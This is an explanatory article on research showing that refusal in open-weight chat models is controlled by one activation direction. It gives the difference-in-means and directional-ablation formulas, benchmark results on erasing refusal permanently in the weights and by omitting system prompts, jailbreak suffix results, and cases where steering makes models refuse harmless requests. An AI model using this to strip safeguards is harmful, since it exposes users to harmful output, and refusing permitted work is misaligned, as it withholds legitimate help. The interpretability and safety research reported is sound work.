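# Refusal as a single direction in a language model's activations, and what removing it shows

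## What is refusal in a chat model, and what is a direction?

A refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's internal activations that largely determines whether the model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction in each of 13 chat models whose parameters anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The finding is part of interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes between its input and output, and it matters for AI safety because refusal is among the main safeguards that developers build into these models.

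### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model asked how to make a bomb will usually reply with something like "Sorry, I cannot help you." If asked how to make a pie, it gives a recipe. Developers don't program this difference by hand. They first train a network to predict text by running an enormous body of writing through it and adjusting its parameters (weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary documents, and little in its training leads it to decline.

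Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Much of the early research on refusal used Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (Nina Panickssery, 2023) quotes Meta's account of the models' safety training. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw an unsafe reply, compared several replies from the model, and picked the safest under a set of guidelines. Meta then trained a second network, called a reward model, on those choices and adjusted the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

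A chat model's refusals come from a large set of numbers, which were adjusted in training until the model's replies matched the annotators' choices well enough. The annotators had guidelines to follow, but the finished model has no line of code telling it to refuse harmful requests, and the people who trained it do not know which of the numbers make it refuse them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

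Chat models of this kind are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

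Each layer of a language model reads from a running sum and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. An activation is the list of numbers the stream holds for one token at one layer, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

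Chat software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the instruction starts and ends and where the reply should begin. A few of these tokens always come between the last word of the instruction and the first word of the reply. These post-instruction tokens are identical for a request about pies and a request about bombs, so any difference between the activations at those positions must come from information that attention heads carried over from the instruction. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at these positions, which are also the last ones the model processes before it produces "Sorry" or "Sure".

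### Directions and projections

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Multiplying the activation and the arrow entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection, a single number that measures how far the activation points along the arrow.

In a two-dimensional example, a model's activations might average (4, 5) over a set of harmful requests and (1, 1) over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4 onto this direction, and the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. A new request whose activation is (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, much closer to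 the harmless average's. Adding a multiple of the direction to an activation is called activation addition, or steering. Adding twice the direction to the new activation gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises its projection to 4.6 and leaves its component at right angles to the direction unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that a projection onto a direction can correspond to something meaningful. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it in a usable form: for a given property, there is a direction such that the projection changes steadily, always the same way, as the property becomes more present in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which this is true only of some concepts. An account of refusal needs only the weak version. Researchers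 have found evidence against the strong version, including features that lie on curved surfaces and features that share a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

Even when a concept has a direction, the method above may not isolate it. Models represent many features in overlapping parts of the same space, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept. If the harmful requests in a sample were also shorter than the harmless ones, or more often about chemistry, the difference in means would partly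 reflect length or chemistry.

Although the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 10 does not necessarily reach the output with its effect intact. John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer reads the altered activation and passes it through nonlinear functions, so the later contributions change too, in ways that don't follow from the sum. Steering often works anyway, but it has to be tested on the particular model and behaviour.

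### Steering refusal before April 2024

Two groups had tried it on refusal, or on something close to refusal, by the end of 2023. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a direction from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The direction could be used to classify new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, to the harmful instructions. One of these, a string of near-nonsense known as an adversarial suffix, reduced the share of harmful requests that Vicuna refused from 99% to 16%. Classification using the direction was still over 90% accurate, so the suffix had not made harmful requests look harmless along that direction.

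Zou and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which raised refusal under the adversarial suffix from 16% to 81%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the share it answered on plain prompts fell from 94% to 86%. A variant that adjusted the activation according to how the model represented the request did slightly better on both measures, at 83% and 88%. They did not report using the harmfulness direction to switch refusal off. In a separate experiment, though, they added a happiness direction to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. Adding a sadness direction left compliance at 0%. The happiness result makes it hard to name a direction after its effect, because a direction extracted from cheerful scenarios also controlled refusal.

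In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a refusal vector from multiple-choice questions, each with one refusing and one complying option. They ran each question through the model twice, ending once with each option's letter, and averaged the differences between the activations at that letter to get the vector. They then added or subtracted it at every position after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the refusing option was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

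The vector did not have the same effect on free text. Panickssery and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate how much refusal each reply showed, on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores were 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 with no steering and 4.62 with it added, so steering had essentially no effect. The multiple-choice result came from a model of a different size, so the two results are not strictly comparable. However, the same open-ended test did detect changes in other behaviours. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and modification, the scores under the same three conditions were 2.30, 2.82 and 4.70.

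In an earlier post, however, Panickssery had subtracted a refusal vector from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which normally declines to offer opinions, and it began to give them on political parties and breakfast cereal. She printed selected examples but no overall rate, and a question about cereal is not a harmful request. So at the start of 2024 researchers could increase refusal by adding a direction, with some drawbacks, but had only scattered signs that they could reduce it.

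### The search for a refusal circuit

Arditi first looked for a circuit rather than a direction, while working in a Berkeley research programme with Panickssery as his mentor. A circuit is a small set of components, such as particular attention heads, that together carry out a task. Looking for one is somewhat like figuring out how compiled software works without its source code. He posted his first results on 8 December 2023, under the handle andyrdt, as *Refusal mechanisms*.

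The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 32 instructions in the same form, each asking how to make a harmful object (half of them) or a harmless one (the other half). The main tool was activation patching, which means storing the model's activations on a harmful instruction, then running it on a harmless instruction with a stored activation swapped in at a single place. If the model now refuses, that activation was enough to cause refusal. To measure the effect, Arditi compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of the reply.

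Arditi found, as expected, that swapping an early activation at the word for the object in effect swaps the object, and that swapping a late activation at the final position swaps the answer. He also found a strong signal in layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the template, a token with no content of its own. Patching there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, though its reply was still plainly about pies. He traced the signal back through the attention heads of layers 5 to 10 and isolated the six that contributed most. Patching only those six produced an answer full of warnings about illegal ingredients, and doubling their contribution produced an outright refusal.

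Suppressing the six heads did not make the model answer harmful requests. Arditi told a commenter that the team had tried giving the heads the outputs they have on a harmless prompt, and had also tried ablating them, but the model still refused strongly. The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and some other pathway was triggering it as well.

In another experiment in the same post, Arditi took the average difference between each head's output on harmful and on harmless prompts, noticed that the six differences were similar, and averaged them into one direction. Adding this direction at the bracket token in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it there suppressed refusal of a harmful request, which disabling the heads had not done.

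He and his collaborators kept looking for the circuit with further patching methods, but found only its "rough outlines", they wrote in April 2024 in a preview of their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In a footnote they suggest why. Research had begun to indicate that fine-tuning changes a model's weights rather little, and that it nudges activations towards regions that elicit the desired behaviour without building new circuits. If refusal arises only in fine-tuning, there may be no dedicated refusal circuit to find.

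Other results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Qian and colleagues in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining. Both results suggest that refusal training could draw on distinctions that the base model already makes.

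Arditi and his collaborators therefore stopped studying individual components and looked for a feature in the residual stream. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, whose presence makes the model refuse. If every refusal depends on that feature, erasing it should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse any request. Both predictions largely held in the 13 models they tested.

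They drew two conclusions from this, and the rest of the subject depends on how far each is right. The hopeful one is that refusal is localized and therefore editable. If one number largely controls refusal, researchers can measure it, and they might weaken it where a model refuses harmless questions or strengthen it where a jailbreak gets through. The other conclusion is that refusal is fragile. Erasing the direction takes no retraining, and anyone who holds a model's weights can write the change into them permanently. Anything localized in this way is just as easy to undo, including a repair made by the same means. The preview presented the result both as validation of interpretability work and as a further sign that the safety training of open models is brittle.

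## What did the 2024 experiments do and find?

Arditi and colleagues posted the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in June 2024 and published the final version at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They tested both predictions from the preview on 13 chat models, using one direction per model, and then measured the change's other effects.

### Models and prompts

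The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). Google and Meta taught Gemma and the Llama models to refuse by training them on judgements about which of several replies was better, while the developers of Qwen and Yi fine-tuned their models on example replies. A result that holds in all five families is unlikely to come from one company's training method or one size of model.

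Arditi and colleagues found each model's direction using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They drew the harmful ones at random from three public collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as describing two benefits of going to college. They tested the direction on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy, and on 100 other instructions from Alpaca. They filtered the sets so that no instruction was used for both finding and testing a direction.

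They scored each reply in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute, but it is crude because a reply can avoid every phrase and still contain nothing harmful. So they also had Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, label each reply safe or unsafe.

The two scores sometimes disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model with its refusal direction removed offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another wrote a "bomb" tutorial that used only harmless kitchen ingredients. Neither reply counts as a refusal, but Llama Guard 2 rated both safe. The opposite happened when a Qwen model declined a request and then outlined what it had declined to provide.

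### The three formulas

For a prompt t, let x(t) be the activation at a given layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues averaged x(t) over the 128 harmful prompts to get a vector μ, and over the 128 harmless prompts to get a vector ν. The difference in means is

r = μ − ν

The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and dividing r by that length gives the direction r̂. The researchers calculated r for each combination of layer and post-instruction token, and kept one vector per model.

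Activation addition makes a model refuse by adding the whole vector:

x′ = x + r

This shifts a harmless prompt's activation by exactly the distance that separates the average harmless prompt from the average harmful one.

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is the projection of x onto r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts this part.

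Suppose the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 1). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 10) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 onto r̂. Its component along r̂ is 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8), and subtracting that leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. The projection onto (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to r̂, is 2 both before and after, so only the component along the refusal direction has changed. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and ablation removes the component along just one direction.

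Arditi and colleagues added r only at the layer they took it from, but they ablated r̂ at every layer and every token. Adding r at one layer is enough to induce refusal, since later layers all read from the same running sum. Ablating r̂ at one layer may not be enough to prevent it, because any later layer could write the direction back.

A simpler way to suppress refusal is to subtract r at one layer. In the experiments, this was about as effective as ablation but disturbed the models more. In the example above, the harmful average has a projection of 7 and the harmless average 2. Subtracting r moves the harmful average to 2, as intended, but it also moves the harmless average to −3, outside the range that either kind of prompt normally produces. Ablation moves both to 0, which is closer to the original harmless average.

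They checked this using cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For Llama 3 8B, the text was the original model's own replies to 100 harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction increased this loss more than ablation did in all 13 models. Zeroing the component therefore damages the model's predictions less than shifting every activation by the same amount, at least on harmless text.

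### What happened to refusal

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the JailbreakBench requests. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and made the replies unsafe. In Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

The standard error on a rate of 15% over 100 requests is about 3.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop. After ablation, the safety classifier still judged 15% of the replies safe, but only 1% contained a refusal phrase, so at least 14% were safe without containing one. The effect therefore looks slightly less complete on the safety score than on the refusal score. Some of these safe replies may be like the flat-Earth reply, where the model answers but the answer is harmless.

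For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model on harmful requests paired with harmful replies, an established way to remove refusals. This brought the refusal rate to 0% and the safe rate to 8%. Ablating one direction came close to these results without using any examples of harmful replies.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether ablation merely stops the model from producing the words it uses to refuse. They asked an ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat the sentence with which the original model refuses a request about bombs, and it did so word for word. The ablated model could still write the refusal but no longer gave it in response to a harmful request, which suggests that the direction acts on something earlier than the choice of words.

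In another check, the ablated model was given five requests and asked which it should accept. It chose the same two as the original model and said it would reject the other three, which were harmful. But its reasons were incoherent. For example, it said it would reject one of the harmful requests because it was a factual question and not a creative one. So what a model says it refuses can stay the same when its behaviour changes, and asking an altered model whether it has safeguards is a poor way to find out.

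As predicted, adding r to the activations also made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked. With r added, it replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it could not provide the information. It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying that doing so would be "illegal and unethical". In both cases, it gave a reason that would suit a harmful request.

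In the April preview, Arditi and his collaborators said it was unsurprising that adding the direction caused refusal, since Zou and colleagues had already increased refusal by adding a harmfulness direction. The new part was turning refusal off, which earlier work had done only in scattered cases. The paper describes the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it stops refusal and adding it causes refusal.

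### Where the direction came from

A base model does not normally refuse harmful requests, so safety training might create the refusal direction. To test this, Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then compared each activation at the last token with the chat model's refusal direction.

The base models' activations pointed strongly along the direction on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones, much as the chat models' did. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety training uses it for refusal. The similarity in activations shows that the base models distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, but not how fine-tuning connects that distinction to refusal. The conclusion fits the earlier result that steering vectors from the Llama 2 base model also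 worked on the chat model. It may also help explain why the result is similar across developers who trained their models differently, since they would all have started with a distinction learned in pretraining.

### HarmBench and the system prompt

The results varied more on HarmBench, a common benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues used its 159 standard harmful requests and a classifier to check whether each reply actually did what the request asked. The attack success rate is the share of requests that passed this check. For this test they wrote the ablation permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to applying it while the model runs.

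HarmBench runs each model with its default system prompt, the text that the developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. They also ran the test without a system prompt, since anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. The last column is for adversarial suffixes optimized separately for each request, on the unaltered model with its default system prompt.

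| Model | Unaltered | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

On Qwen, ablation succeeded on 78% to 84% of requests, about as well as suffixes made for each request. On Llama 2 with its default system prompt, it succeeded on only 4% to 23%, less often than the suffixes did. Without the system prompt, the rate on Llama 2 rose to between 61% and 80%.

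The wording of the default prompts alone does not account for the difference. Llama 2's prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's just tells it that it is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models, the attack success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B.

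They then ran ablated Llama 2 7B and ablated Qwen 7B with 12 different system prompts, ranging from an empty one to several that stressed safety. Llama 2's success rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. They suggest that Llama 2 responds more to system-level instructions in general, but leave the question for more systematic study.

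In ablated Llama 2 the direction was gone from every layer, yet an instruction to be safe still prevented most harmful replies. This limits the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. Either the instruction works through some other part of the activations, or the model avoids harm without using the refusal mechanism, for example by giving a harmless answer. The HarmBench rates can't distinguish these explanations because they measure only whether the model did what the request asked. The chat templates the paper lists for the main experiments contain no system prompt, which probably explains why the JailbreakBench results looked so uniform across the models.

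### What else changed

Ablation would show little about refusal if it stopped refusals by making the model incoherent, so Arditi and colleagues ran the original and ablated versions of each model on standard benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains math word problems. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage scores before and after ablation for the largest model in each family.

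| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

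Except in Qwen 7B, removing the direction moved no score on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K by more than 1.5 points, and some scores rose. Apart from TruthfulQA, the average drop across all 13 models was under 1%, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on a test of common-sense reasoning. The two other small Qwen models lost no more than a point on GSM8K, so the loss in Qwen 7B does not look like a general effect of the method.

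The TruthfulQA score fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest of each family. The largest drop was 5.9 points, in Yi 6B. Arditi and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what the models had learned to refuse. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Llama 3 8B replied that the question rested on a misconception and that there is no conclusive evidence for alien ships. The ablated version said there was no definitive proof, but went along with the premise and suggested motives for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic.

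If that example is typical, ablation made the model less inclined to challenge the person asking, rather than removing what it knows about UFOs. Earlier work that removed safeguards by fine-tuning found the same drop on TruthfulQA, which supports this reading, though Arditi and colleagues argue from examples and did not test it directly. If it is right, the direction they identified by its effect on outright refusal also affects milder forms of pushing back. This side effect would matter because users of an altered model might get more misinformation on questions that the original would have answered with a correction.

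On a random sample of harmless instructions, the original and ablated Llama 3 8B gave almost indistinguishable replies, and many were identical. The benchmark scores are a weaker measure of chat quality than they might appear, because Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's practice at the time and ran the tests without the chat template, the format the models use with people. They were interested in how much each score changed, not its absolute level, and they describe every one of their coherence measures as flawed in some way.

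### What Arditi and colleagues left open

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* presents its results as an existence proof. It shows that a direction with these effects exists in each model, but does not claim to have found the best one. The extraction relies on several heuristics, and a better method might give a cleaner direction. So when ablation leaves some refusal in place, refusal may not depend on one direction, or the difference in means may have missed part of that direction.

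They also made no claim about what the direction means. They named it for its effect, and it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. They did not work out how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. Their analysis of how an adversarial suffix suppresses the direction covers one suffix on one small model.

The last limit is that the experiments covered only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warned that the finding might not extend to larger, proprietary or later models. In the preview, they had explained that future chat models would be larger and that developers might fine-tune them differently.

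### Larger and newer models

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that directional ablation could still largely remove refusal in an open model with 320 billion parameters, although some refusal persisted in a few categories of content. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five newer models with their predecessors and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove; the result depended on the pair of models. Both studies used open models because ablation requires access to a model's internals, so they don't show whether the findings hold for the leading proprietary models.

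### Other languages

Arditi and colleagues extracted and tested their directions only on English prompts, so they might have found a mechanism for refusal or only something tied to the English words in harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by translating the prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They used 572 harmful test requests per language and newer models than the 2024 paper, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The replies were translated back into English, and an automatic judge decided whether each one complied.

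The unaltered models complied with harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. Ablating the direction that Wang and colleagues had extracted from English prompts increased compliance substantially in every language. In Yoruba, for example, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rate rose from 57% to 87%.

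A direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked as well as the English one. Ablating any of the three raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages, in models from three different families. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. The direction therefore cannot encode English wording, and a model seems to use much the same direction in every language where it refuses reliably. Wang and colleagues took all their directions from such languages, which they call safety-aligned.

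Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, asked what happens when the model rarely refuses in the source language. The study used one model, Qwen2.5 14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

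Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99% and brought it close to 100% in Bashkir and Tajik. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from about 5% to 93%. The Tajik direction raised it only to 33%, and the Bashkir direction had almost no effect, with compliance at 6%.

High compliance after ablation proves little where it was already high before. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for increase the ablation had used up:

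Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction on Belarusian, Δ is (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.99, so ablation removed nearly all the remaining refusal. Δ is 0.00 for the Tajik direction on Tajik, and −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir, because compliance there fell from 88% to 72% after ablation.

Directions from languages with little refusal were clearly weaker and less reliable. Ivanova concludes that they fail on every target, which is too strong, because ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. A plausible reason for the weakness is that if a model complies with nine in ten harmful requests in a language, its average activation on those requests contains little refusal for a difference in means to pick up. The weakness may therefore come from the extraction rather than from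 a separate mechanism for Tajik, which would fit with the English direction working in Tajik.

Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Using the direction as a repair would therefore protect users of Bashkir and Tajik much less well than users of English. These numbers come from a single model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who knows Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations.

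Researchers disagree about why models refuse less in such languages. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests are often poorly separated in the activations for languages other than English, so the refusal signal is weak. Ivanova found the same pattern using a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight clusters that are far apart. The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, and below 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

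*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models recognize harm in languages with little training data but fail to act on it. Averaged over several model families, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in languages with abundant training data, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little. But a direction taken from the languages with abundant data distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all 23 languages. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 0.85 for most of the languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the direction could restore refusal, but the amount needed differed between the groups of languages.

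Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reached a similar view after testing three models in 18 languages. They translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of the same structure and length. In Swahili, Qwen2.5 7B answered 96% of the harmful requests and Aya Expanse 8B answered 95%. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.85 for Swahili and the other languages in its group. They argue that the models represent these requests as harmful and that the refusal mechanism is intact, but that the requests do not project far enough onto the refusal direction to trigger it. This explanation depends partly on the threshold for triggering a refusal, which they set themselves.

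The two explanations are partly compatible. Ifebi and colleagues also found that clusters of harmful and harmless requests became less distinct in languages with less training data, including some where the classifier still worked. A classifier needs only to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, which it can do even when both groups lie below the level at which the model refuses. The papers conflict on the languages with the least data. In *Minionese*, the classifier's accuracy for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the later layers, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports results far above chance for even its weakest languages. If the *Minionese* result is right, adding the refusal direction in Yoruba or Zulu would do little to help a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

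## Does the direction stand for harm or for refusing?

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Because the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, we can't tell from this difference whether the direction represents the harmfulness of a request or the model's upcoming refusal.

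If the direction represents harm, an ablated model can't distinguish a request about bombs from one about pies. If it represents refusing, the ablated model may still distinguish the two requests but answer both. Developers might then still be able to detect harmful requests from the activations of a model that no longer refuses them.

Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses can show whether its activations track harm or refusal. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. Its activations for this question should resemble those for other harmless requests if they track harm, or those for a refused request about bombs if they track refusal.

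### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, ran this comparison on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They had noticed that deleting the chat template's post-instruction tokens lowered the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still had the whole request, so part of the process that leads to refusal seems to happen at the template tokens.

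They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused, and separately over harmless requests that it answered. They then measured how close a new activation h was to each average using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

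s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, then s is 0.3 and the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows which average the unusual requests should be closer to under each explanation.

| Request | If activations track harm | If activations track refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
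| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Both kinds of request matched the harm column at the last instruction token in all three models. They matched the refusal column at the last template token, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token gave the harm pattern for both kinds of request in every model.

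These results are averages, and individual requests varied. In Llama 2, many but not all of the harmful requests that the model answered had positive harm scores. The harmless average also included some alarming-sounding requests that the models had answered, which may have moved it closer to the refused ones. That wouldn't explain why the same refused requests moved to the other side at the last template token.

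Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the split on 15 models from four developers, using the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. For two models A and B, they kept only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π(A) be the chance that A's harm score ranks a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way for B. They then calculated

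Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both models had the same score for every prompt and π(A) were 0.7, π(B) would have to be 0.3, because B answered exactly the prompts A refused. Π would then be 0. If each model's score followed its own refusals, π(A) and π(B) could both be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, while Π was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal phrase. So the score at the last instruction token depends mostly on the request, and the score at the last template token depends much more on what the particular model will do. The test can't detect a plan to refuse that all the models share, since that would also give a Π of 0.

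### The reply-inversion test

Clustering shows only that activations correlate with harm or refusal, so Zhao and colleagues computed two vectors to test cause and effect. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered requests at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

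Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. Refusal rates can't show whether the two directions do different things, because a model that represents a request as harmful will usually refuse it.

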